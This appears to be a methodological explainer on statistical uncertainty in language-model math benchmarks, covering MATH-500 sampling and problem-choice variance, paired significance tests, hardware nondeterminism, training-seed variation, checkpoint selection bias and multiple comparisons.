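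Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the sampling part for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which scores 84.9% on MATH-500. Its variance was 1.175 squared points for a single run through the 500 problems, which is a standard deviation of 1.08 points, and 0.367 for the average of three runs. The total variance at this accuracy is 2.56 squared points, so the choice of problems accounts for the other 1.39:

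| Answers per problem | Variance from sampling | Variance from choice of problems | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.175 | 1.39 | 1.60 points |
| 3 | 0.367 | 1.39 | 1.33 points |
| 10 | 0.110 | 1.39 | 1.22 points |
| unlimited | 0 | 1.39 | 1.18 points |

Ten times the computing reduces the standard error by only a quarter. Unlimited sampling would still leave about 1.2 points.

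Up to about ten runs, the measured sampling variance is inversely proportional to the number of runs, as expected. At 60 runs, the published figure is 0.010 instead of the expected 0.020, probably because the researchers drew the averages from a limited pool, so averages over many runs shared many of the same ones. For planning, it is safer to divide the single-run variance by the number of runs.

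As with pass@k, the interval for a claim about these exact 500 problems need only include the sampling noise, not the 1.2 points. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to a driving test with a published list of questions, where knowing those particular questions is the goal. But the usual claim is about mathematical ability, so the interval should include both kinds of noise.

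MATH-500 is a random sample of the 5,000 MATH test problems, whereas most benchmarks are only treated as random samples for convenience. The interval is therefore valid for those 5,000 problems. It gives less support to claims about competition mathematics in general, because the 5,000 were not drawn at random from a larger set.

Papers on reinforcement learning often plot the MATH-500 score against training steps. Every point on these curves uses the same 500 problems, so, as Wang points out, the wiggles show none of the noise from the choice of problems. Even when two curves are clearly separated, one method could be ahead throughout training because it happens to suit these problems.

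### Two ways to get the noise wrong

With 16 answers per problem, the standard error should be calculated from the 500 per-problem average scores. The 16 answers to one problem aren't independent evidence about mathematical ability, because the problem is equally hard each time. Setting $N = 8{,}000$ in the formula treats all the answers as independent and, for the model above, gives a standard error of 0.40 points instead of the correct 1.21.

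Treating related questions as independent also makes the standard error too small. Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. On MATH, this would matter if a team added copies of the problems with new wording or numbers to its test and counted each copy as a new problem.

Miller advises against using greedy decoding to remove sampling noise, because lowering the temperature can turn that noise into noise from the choice of problems. Suppose the chances $p_i$ on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. Greedy decoding rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which raises the variance to 1/4, the same as the total variance of one sampled answer per question. The greedy score is therefore no more precise than a single sampled run, and averaging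 repeated greedy runs cannot make it more precise. Wang saw much the same on a programming benchmark, where the total noise was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from the choice of problems at 0.2 and from sampling at 0.8.

### Compare the models problem by problem

Two models tend to fail on the same problems, so pairing their results by problem removes much of the noise in the difference, as in the bootstrap for pass@k. With one answer per problem from each model, a paired test uses only the problems that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

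Let $W$ be the number of problems that only the trained model solved and $L$ the number that only the starting model solved. If training had made no difference, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and $W - L$ would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{W+L}$. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{W-L}{\sqrt{W+L}}$$

The p-value is the chance of an imbalance at least this large if the coin is fair. If the trained model alone solves 30 problems and the starting model alone solves 20, the gain is 2 points, $z = 10/\sqrt{50} = 1.41$, and $p$ is about 0.16, so luck could easily produce a gain this large. With 40 against 20, the gain is 4 points, $z = 20/\sqrt{60} = 2.58$, and $p$ is about 0.01.

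| Only trained model correct | Only starting model correct | Gain | 95% interval | $p$, normal approximation | $p$, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 points | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 20 | 2 points | −0.8 to 4.8 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 50 | 2 points | −2.1 to 6.1 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 20 | 4 points | 1.0 to 7.0 | 0.01 | 0.013 |

The exact values come from the binomial distribution and are preferable, since any statistics package can compute them. The intervals use the standard error

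$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q_W + q_L - (q_W - q_L)^2}{N}}$$

where $q_W = W/N$ and $q_L = L/N$.

A two-point gain can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many problems only one of the two models solved, and that number can't be worked out from the average scores. Suppose the 4-point gain was from 80% to 84%. Someone who had only those averages would get a standard error of 2.4 points and a $p$ of 0.10, and would wrongly attribute the gain to noise. This is a good reason to publish the results on every problem, which fit in a 500-line file. Miller asks for the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

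When a paper gives only averages, the standard error of a single score can serve as a rule-of-thumb estimate of the paired standard error of a difference. Wang found that the two were usually close across more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, with one answer per problem. At 85% on MATH-500, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a single-run gain below about 3.1 points is not significant at the usual 5% level.

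The rule follows from a simple model of how difficulty varies. Wang assumes that two similar models have the same chance $u$ of solving any given problem, and that these chances follow a Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution, which puts most problems near 0 or near 1. Each model's answer then varies around $u$, which gives the difference a variance of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[2u(1-u)\right] = p(1-p)$$

This is the variance of one model's single answer.

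The statistical model also implies that sampling should account for half of a single score's variance. Measurements by Hochlehnert and colleagues provide a separate check. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the predicted sampling variance is 1.28 squared points, and they measured 1.175. For two models that other teams trained further from it, the predictions are 1.07 and 1.09, and the measured values are 1.05 and 0.94. These predictions are quite close for a statistical model with no free parameters. It works less well for tests where language models can guess, such as multiple choice, and it may fail when one of the two language models being compared has severe formatting problems, because the same problems are then no longer hard for both.

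### When each problem has several answers

With several answers per problem, a model no longer simply solves a problem or fails it, so evaluators can't count wins and losses. The paired method needs only a small change:

1. For each problem, compute each model's share of correct answers, and subtract the starting model's share from the trained model's. If they got 3 of 4 and 2 of 4, the difference is $d_i = 0.25$.
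2. Average the 500 differences. This is the gain in pass@1.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the 500 differences and divide it by $\sqrt{500}$. This is the standard error.
4. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors for a 95% interval.

With one answer per problem, this gives the same intervals as the table above. The paired bootstrap gives nearly the same result. One way to avoid writing the code is to use *evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons. According to its paper, every routine in it is decades old.

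The calculation assumes that the problems are independent, that each answer is a fresh draw, and that there are enough problems for the average difference to follow a normal distribution. The two models may have different numbers of answers per problem. The calculation also treats both models as fixed, so it leaves out the variation between training runs. A new training seed changes the model on all 500 problems at once, and you can't measure the size of that change by sampling more answers from one trained model.

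The same interval contains both kinds of noise. To see what more sampling would buy, Miller splits the variance of the measured gain:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)$$

Here $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per problem, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average sampling variances of one answer. The remaining term, $\omega^2$, is the variance across problems of the true difference between the models. It is zero if training helps equally on all problems and large if training helps a lot on some and hurts on others. The formula for a claim about these 500 problems only does not include $\omega^2$.

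Pairing makes $\omega^2$ small. On MATH-500, Wang drew about 1,000 answers per problem from each model and found that the paired noise from the choice of problems was typically less than half the paired noise from sampling. For two models like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, sampling contributes $\sqrt{2 \times 1.175} = 1.5$ points to the standard error of a single-run difference, so the choice of problems contributes less than 0.8 points. Without pairing, the choice of problems would contribute about 1.7. Most of the noise that remains after pairing therefore comes from sampling, and drawing more answers per problem reduces it. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

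The observed differences $d_i$ include leftover sampling noise, which can distort an estimate of $\omega^2$ based on a few answers per problem. With five answers per problem, Wang found errors of around 70% in the estimated variance when that noise was not subtracted. This correction matters only for planning. The interval from the four steps above doesn't need it, because the leftover noise is part of the uncertainty.

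With enough answers and enough problems, even a gain of 0.1 points becomes statistically significant. That doesn't make it worth having, so a team should decide in advance how large a gain would matter.

### Evaluation seeds, GPUs and rounding errors

Many papers report the spread across a few evaluation seeds as their error bar, but three runs give a very rough estimate of it. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues list a standard deviation of 0.3 points from three runs on MATH-500, while the figure from many runs is 1.08. The results on individual problems give a much better estimate from the same data. If $\hat p_i$ is the share of $K$ answers to problem $i$ that were correct, the sampling variance of one run is

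$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$$

In a simulated example with 100 problems and 5 answers to each, Wang found that the variance of this estimate was about 1/500 that of the estimate from five run averages.

With a standard deviation of 1.08 points, choosing a seed carelessly or to get a better score can also matter. Across 20 runs of the same model, the highest and lowest scores should differ by about 4 points, and the best run should beat the average by about 2. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the same model's single-run standard deviation is 6.3 points. *ReasonBENCH*, a set of repeated tests on six benchmarks, found that scores often varied enough between runs to change which model or method ranked higher.

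Fixing the seed or using greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same score either. Computers round every intermediate result, so the order of additions matters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, $256 + 1$ rounds back to 256, so $(256+1)+1 = 256$ while $256+(1+1) = 258$. The batch size, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs affect the order in which the software adds numbers. A rounding difference usually doesn't change which token the model generates, but it can when two tokens are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then be entirely different.

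*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much this moves scores under greedy decoding. These are the standard deviations on MATH-500, in points, with the number of GPUs held at two or four and other hardware settings varied:

| Model | bfloat16, 2 GPUs | bfloat16, 4 GPUs | float16, 2 GPUs | float16, 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.61 | 1.60 | 1.44 | 0.61 |
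| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.70 | 1.41 | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.29 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Each figure seems to come from only a handful of runs, so each is rough. Together, they show that rounding alone can move a greedy MATH-500 score about as much as changing the evaluation seed moves a sampled one. Float16, which keeps three more binary digits than bfloat16, mostly helped the two instruction-tuned models but not the two distilled ones. The distilled models write much longer answers, so a rounding error has more chances to change a token.

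The effect is larger on smaller tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's greedy accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 9 points across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and its answer lengths varied by up to 9,000 tokens. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), which summarises these experiments, reports that reasoning models' outputs diverged within about 100 tokens on essentially every problem.

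Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, and they report similar discrepancies on MATH-500. They tried to eliminate these differences in stages. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.3% on AIME 2024 at one site and 11.3% at another, although both used identical software and A100 GPUs. After they forced deterministic operations, OpenThinker2-7B still scored 53.0% on A100s and 57.1% on H100s. Even in consecutive tests on the same cluster, another model's scores ranged from 19.3% to 23.0%. They conclude that hardware and software add 2 to 5 points of unavoidable noise.

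That may be too pessimistic. If each of these AIME scores is an average of ten runs, as in the team's other tests, sampling noise gives the differences a standard error of around 2 points. Gaps of about 4 points are then somewhat unusual but not extraordinary, especially if they are the largest of many comparisons. Rounding errors may act like a new seed, in which case the sampling variance already includes them and more runs will average them out. They would be a separate problem only if one type of GPU consistently gave higher scores, and a team can avoid that problem by running both models on the same machines with the same settings.

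Engineers can also remove the rounding differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* proposes LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits but does the arithmetic in 32. Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU routines that give the same result at any batch size, but matrix multiplication is about 20% slower and the results still depend on the type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* extends this approach to give identical results on different GPU types.

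Averaging several runs reduces the error in the score. Exact repeatability is useful for finding bugs and checking someone else's result, but it doesn't make the score more accurate, because a repeatable run is still one draw out of many possible ones. Even one training step changes the model, so the old draw is no longer comparable.

### Small subsets and scores near 100%

Intervals of ±1.96 standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages over many independent problems are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how many problems this takes by simulating tens of thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. With 100 problems, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer problems they contained it even less often. Coverage from bootstrap intervals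 also fell short of 95%.

All 500 problems together are usually enough, but the benchmark's subsets often aren't. If a model solves all 43 level 1 problems, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}$$

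with $z = 1.96$. For 43 out of 43 it runs from 91.8% to 100%, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior runs from 92.0% to 99.9%. Scores near the maximum cause the same problem on the full test. A model that solves 497 of the 500 has a normal interval that extends above 100%, while its Wilson interval is 98.3% to 99.8%.

For paired comparisons, the number of disagreements matters more than the number of problems. Two strong models may disagree on only 12 of the 500 problems, in which case the exact test is the right choice. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues apply their Bayesian method to average accuracy as well as pass@k in *Don't Pass@𝑘*. The method also allows outcomes besides right and wrong, so an evaluator could treat a response with no readable boxed answer as a separate category.

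### The smallest gain a test can detect

Before running a comparison, a team can work out whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting the gain it hopes for. Miller defines the minimum detectable effect as the true gain that a test would find significant 80% of the time, using a 5% significance level. It equals $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors:

$$\delta = 2.80\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)}$$

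The table below applies this to a paired comparison of two models near 85% accuracy. It uses the sampling variance measured for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B for both, and sets the paired noise from the choice of problems at half the sampling noise, the top of the range that Wang found typical. The gains are in points:

| Problems | 1 answer each | 4 answers each | 16 answers each | Unlimited answers |
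|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.7 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 500 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

For models near 60% accuracy, the smallest detectable gain is roughly 40% larger, because more problems have success rates well away from 0% and 100%. If the claim is only about the same 500 problems, 16 answers per problem would be enough to detect a gain of 1.1 points.

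A true gain of 2 points has only about a one in five chance of reaching significance in a single run on MATH-500. To be significant, the measured gain must be at least 3.4 points. If researchers mostly publish significant results, small true gains will therefore look much larger in print than they are.

For the same amount of computing, adding problems helps more than adding answers per problem. The smallest detectable gain is 1.5 points with one answer to each of the 5,000 original test problems, but 2.4 points with 16 answers to each problem in the 500-problem subset, which takes more computing. Only teams that train on the original 7,500 problems can use the full test set, because the 12,000-problem training split includes most of it.

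## Compare training runs when there are only a few

A paired test on MATH-500 can show that one trained model is better than another, but not that its training method is better. Each model comes from a single training run, and more answers from that model don't show what a second run would have produced.

Suppose the true accuracy of models trained by one method varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, and sampling one answer per problem adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.08 points. Testing a single run with 16 answers per problem then estimates the method's average accuracy with a standard error of 1.04 points. Testing four runs with four answers per problem each uses the same total number of answers but reduces the standard error to 0.57 points.

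### How many runs a comparison needs

The usual test treats each training run as one observation. The team tests every run in the same way, calculates one average score per run, and compares the two groups of averages. With $R$ runs per method and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs of the same method, the difference between the methods is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds

$$t_{2R-2}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}}$$

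Here $t_{2R-2}$ is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with $2R-2$ degrees of freedom. It is larger than the familiar 1.96 because a few runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. For $s = 1$ point:

| Runs per method | $t$ | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | undefined | cannot be calculated |
| 2 | 4.30 | 4.3 points |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 2.10 | 0.9 points |

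The difference needed to pass the test grows in proportion to $s$. With three runs per method, a true difference of 2.3 points would pass only about half the time, and the true difference has to be about 3.1 points for an 80% chance. When a team compares three runs with their fixed starting model, only the trained runs vary, but there are fewer runs to estimate $s$, so the average gain must exceed 2.5 points.

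A team can't estimate $s$ from one run per method, but it can borrow a value from a similar published experiment. If that value is 1 point, two single runs have to differ by about 2.8 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. This threshold is reliable only if the team's own runs vary about as much as the published ones.

Single runs are still common. *Learn from the Gap* (2026), which proposes a change to GRPO, reports no error bars. Its checklist attributes this to the high cost of training and cites consistent gains across several algorithms and model types instead. Such consistency is some evidence that the method works, because each new model requires a new training run. A method no better than its rival would win five out of five independent comparisons only one time in 32. This argument holds only if the team reports every comparison it ran.

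Repeated evaluations of one model can also be mistaken for repeated training runs. In an appendix, *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) correctly averages five test scores for each trained model before reporting the standard deviation over three training runs. Treating all 15 scores as independent would understate the standard error. If the standard deviation were 1 point between training runs and 0.3 points between repeated tests of the same model, the standard error would be 0.27 points instead of the correct 0.58. The paper's main results, however, come from the first training run alone.

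### Using the same seeds for both methods

Many teams give both methods the same training seeds and compare the runs in pairs. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) has a worked example on problems with images. The new method beat DAPO by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points with three seeds. The average is 3.15 and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.61, so

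$$t = \frac{3.15}{0.61/\sqrt{3}} \approx 9.0$$

With two degrees of freedom, $p = 0.012$ and the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 4.7 points.

Pairing helps only if the same seed tends to make both methods do well or both do badly. Here it didn't. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.61, whereas independent runs with the same spreads would give about 0.47. Pairing helped a great deal in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), which compares GRPO with a variant on six mathematics benchmarks. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the variant led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Those leads have a standard deviation of 0.17, whereas independent runs would have given about 0.76.

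Two methods trained with the same seed usually see the same problems in the same order. Their answers start to differ after the first update, so nobody can predict how strongly the random variation in their scores will be correlated, and three pairs of runs are too few to estimate that correlation. A team should therefore choose between the paired and the unpaired test before seeing the scores.

With three runs per method, some tests can't give a significant result. Six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so a test based only on their ranking can't give a p-value below 0.05 one-sided or 0.10 two-sided, even when every run of one method beats every run of the other.

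### How much training seeds change the score

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem well before they began training language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes simulated robot-control experiments by Henderson and colleagues (2018), in which changing only the random seed produced learning curves that did not overlap. It also describes a reanalysis by Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in which several well-known improvements on Atari games vanished or reversed once the comparison accounted for statistical uncertainty.

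Measurements for RLVR on MATH are scarcer. The most detailed come from *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026), which reports GRPO runs on Qwen3.5-4B with three seeds each for full training, which updates all the weights, and LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) reports the spread over three GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

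| Training | Test | Scores of the three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Qwen3.5-4B, all weights | MATH-500 | 89.71, 87.81, 90.26 | 1.29 |
| The same three models | full MATH test | 91.66, 90.24, 92.45 | 1.12 |
| GRPO, Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | MATH-500 | 77.19, 78.57, 76.85 | 0.91 |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | average 75.5 | 0.4 |

The second of the Qwen3.5-4B models trained on all weights is weaker than the others. It came last on MATH-500, the full test and the validation problems, and it scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, against 44.3% and 47.4% for the others. Sampling noise alone would be unlikely to put the same model last every time. With a standard deviation of 1.29 points between runs, two methods with three runs each would have to differ by 2.9 points on MATH-500 for the difference to be statistically significant. These runs lasted only 16 training steps, so they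 are little guide to the spread after several hundred.

Three runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. The 95% interval extends from about half the estimate to six times the estimate, which is 0.2 to 2.5 points for the estimate of 0.4 and 0.7 to 8.1 points for the estimate of 1.29. Both experiments are therefore compatible with a true value of 1 or 2 points.

Papers also differ in what the seed controls. In the GRPO experiments of *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to find the right place to click on a screen, the seed determined which 8,000 prompts the run used, their order and the answers sampled during training. The starting weights were identical, and accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points between three runs. Sampled answers matter in reinforcement learning because they determine the next update, so a lucky correct answer to a hard problem changes the model that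 generates all later answers.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* has the largest effect reported recently, a 7.7-point gap between the best and worst of three training runs, which scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The researchers changed the training seed, which set the initial LoRA weights and the data order, and used greedy decoding throughout. This measurement differs from RLVR results on MATH because the researchers used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA and tested on a set of Greek reasoning problems.

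The standard deviation estimated from the three scores is 4.4 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The weak run also omitted the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may explain much of its lower score. Two scores close together and one far below suggest that training occasionally goes wrong, and a standard deviation describes that kind of variation poorly.

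Because of this result, the researchers still withdrew five conclusions about data and training recipes, each based on a difference smaller than 7.7 points. They calculated that a 90% chance of detecting the largest of these effects, 6.3 points, would require about 11 runs per condition, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. They kept one finding, a 6.9-point effect of adding a second phase of training, which was based on 15 separately trained models with various recipes. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels among the models to see how often chance produces a difference that large, gave $p = 0.0008$. Teams that run many ablations can reuse them for such a test, provided the choice being tested isn't confounded with another.

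Averages can also hide which claims a set of runs supports. *QLPO* (2026) proposes a version of GRPO that produces shorter answers. Over three seeds on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 69.0% across five benchmarks and GRPO averaged 68.7%, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5. This 0.3-point difference is not significant, since it would have to be about 1 point. The drop in average answer length, from 9,256 tokens to 6,753, is significant, but only narrowly, because length varied by about 1,000 tokens between seeds.

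*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a comparison of GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO on AIME problems, has a similar split between measures:

| Training seed | Lead of Cue-GRPO on pass@1 | Lead on pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 42 | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The sign of the lead is the same for all three seeds on pass@256 but varies on pass@1. The main experiment used seed 42, which gave the largest lead on both measures. Someone who read only that experiment would have concluded that pass@1 improved by 1 point, which the other two runs don't support.

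### Reporting the best checkpoint

A team may test ten checkpoints from one run on MATH-500 and report the highest score. Part of that score is luck. Suppose the ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent noise of 1.08 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint looks $1.54 \times 1.08 \approx 1.7$ points better than it is. The bias depends on the number of checkpoints and on how precisely the team tests each one:

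| Checkpoints tested | Bias, 1 answer per problem | Bias, 16 answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 0.4 points |
| 20 | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |

In practice, checkpoints differ in quality, so some of the best one's lead is usually real and the bias is smaller than in the table. If two methods are each scored on their best of ten checkpoints, most of the bias cancels when you compare them, but it remains in each method's gain over the starting model, which has only one checkpoint.

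The rule for choosing a checkpoint can determine which run looks better. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports two runs, with different seeds, that each trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on GSM8K for 200 steps. One run peaked at 55.3% at step 150 and finished 3.3 points lower. The other reached its highest score, 53.6%, at the end. The first run therefore scores higher only if researchers compare each run's best checkpoint rather than its last.

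Scoring a fresh set of answers from the chosen checkpoint removes the bias from sampling and takes little extra compute. The checkpoint may still suit these 500 problems better than other problems, so it is safer to choose it on separate validation problems, as the Qwen3.5-4B experiments did, or to fix the number of training steps in advance. Choosing on validation problems inflates the highest validation score but not the MATH-500 score.

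### Unequal tuning and many comparisons

The same bias arises when a team tries several learning rates, reward rules or prompts and keeps the best. This distorts the comparison when the new method gets nine attempts and the old one gets a single set of default values. The old method may also do badly because the defaults don't suit the model. In the GSM8K experiments, accuracy peaked at step 30 and then fell by 10 points with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, while at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ the model was still improving when the test ended at step 80.

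*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) tests the hypothesis that GRPO does better than fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, but the researchers tuned the fine-tuning more thoroughly. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length on each of three datasets, 27 runs in total, and kept the best on validation data. For GRPO, they used one recipe from an earlier paper without any search. Poorly chosen fine-tuning settings therefore can't explain an advantage for GRPO, although a loss for GRPO would have been hard to interpret.

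Testing many variants on many benchmarks will also produce some significant differences by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 5% is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.25%. The count should include comparisons that the team ran but left out of the paper.

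Winning on six benchmarks with one training run is weaker evidence than it seems, because all six scores come from the same model. In the three Qwen3.5-4B runs, the unlucky seed lowered the scores on both years of AIME and both versions of MATH, and only the GSM8K score did not fall. A lucky seed would have raised scores across benchmarks in the same way, without any change of method.

### Released models tested again

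Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models that other teams had trained and released. They used one evaluation program, LightEval, on rented machines with a single A100 GPU each, and tuned the sampling settings for each model. Models built on Qwen2.5-Math could write up to 4,096 tokens and most others up to 32,768. The MATH-500 results are averages over three evaluation seeds:

| Starting model and its score | Further-trained model | Score | Gain |
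|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, 84.9% | Open-RS3 | 84.2% | −0.7 |
| | STILL-3 | 86.6% | +1.7 |
| | DeepScaleR | 87.8% | +2.9 |
| | FastCuRL | 87.9% | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, 94.1% | Light-R1 | 93.5% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 64.3% | LIMR | 76.5% | +12.2 |
| | SimpleRLZoo | 76.9% | +12.6 |
| | Oat-Zero | 79.4% | +15.1 |
| | official instruction-tuned model | 82.9% | +18.6 |
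| Qwen2.5-7B, 64.6% | official instruction-tuned model | 77.1% | +12.5 |
| | SimpleRLZoo | 77.9% | +13.3 |
| | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 83.9% | +19.3 |

They describe STILL-3's improvement as not significant and DeepScaleR's as significant across benchmarks, but they don't name a test. A rough check on MATH-500 is consistent with both descriptions. The difference between two of the 1.5-billion-parameter models has a standard error of about 1.15 points, including both sampling noise and the choice of problems. STILL-3's gain is 1.5 standard errors, and DeepScaleR's is 2.5.

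FastCuRL and DeepScaleR are harder to tell apart than their descriptions suggest. FastCuRL scored slightly higher on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, but the researchers call its gains modest and say they did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. They also compared nine models with this one starting model. After a Bonferroni correction, a gain would need to be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant, and neither model would reach that on MATH-500 alone.

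The gains over the Qwen base models are far too large to be noise, even though most of the trained models score below the official instruction-tuned versions. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning still works better than reinforcement learning in this setting, except in the case of Open-Reasoner-Zero. But the comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because Qwen's developers used their own data and also applied reinforcement learning when they made the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math models.

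Each row describes one released set of weights. A significant gain for DeepScaleR means that someone choosing between the two models should expect better answers from DeepScaleR. It doesn't show how well the recipe would do in a second run, or whether the team released the best of several attempts. That uncertainty hardly matters for Oat-Zero, because its 15-point gain is more than ten times the spread between GRPO runs in the experiments above, and two other teams got gains of 12 points from the same model. But a different seed could plausibly remove half of a 2- or 3-point gain, so the uncertainty matters a lot there.

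### Agreement between runs, problem by problem

An average gain can be close to zero because training did nothing, or because it helped on some problems and hurt on others. Results on individual problems can separate these cases if there are at least two runs. Suppose two runs each raise accuracy by 20 points on the same 40 of the 500 problems and lower it by 20 points on the same 40 others, which leaves the average unchanged. The team samples 16 answers per problem from each trained model and compares them with a separate set of 16 answers per problem from the starting model. With sampling noise like that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the correlation between the two runs' gains on the 500 problems would be about 0.47. If training had changed nothing, the correlation would be within 0.09 of zero 95% of the time.

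Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, studied this kind of agreement in eighteen trained models. Eight started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, including DeepScaleR, ProRL, STILL-3 and Open-RS3, and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Sixteen were public models, and Duan trained the other two by distillation from one of them. The procedure was as follows:

1. Pool problems from MATH-500, AIME and other competitions, remove those that appear in six public training sets, and add 268 newer ones, for a total of 1,532.
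2. Draw up to 256 answers per problem from each starting model and 64 from each trained model.
3. Keep the problems that the starting model solves at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts.
4. Calculate each run's gain on each problem.
5. Split the runs into two halves, average the gains within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across problems. Repeat for every possible split.

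If the halves correlate at $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average over all the runs, $R = 2r/(1+r)$. No prediction made before training can be expected to correlate with that average at more than $\sqrt{R}$, which Duan calls the noise ceiling. The ceiling was 0.90 for eight independent runs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which corresponds to $r \approx 0.68$, and 0.89 for five runs from the distilled model. Models trained by different groups with different algorithms therefore improved on largely the same hard problems.

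The ceiling applies to the average over many runs, and single runs agree much less. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the effect shared between runs accounted for 36% of the variance in one run's gains, and sampling noise for 7%. The other 57% was specific to that run, and Duan's data can't separate the effects of seed, training data and algorithm. Averaging eight runs leaves the shared part at 0.36 but reduces the rest from 0.64 to 0.08, so the ceiling is 0.9 even though the shared effect is modest.

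Part of the agreement comes from the method, because every run's gain is calculated by subtracting the same estimate of the starting model's success rate. If the estimate for a problem is too low by chance, every run seems to have improved on that problem. With separate estimates for the two halves, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84. With the shared estimate and only problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions, the ceilings were 0.89 for both starting models, so memorised test problems probably don't explain most of the agreement.

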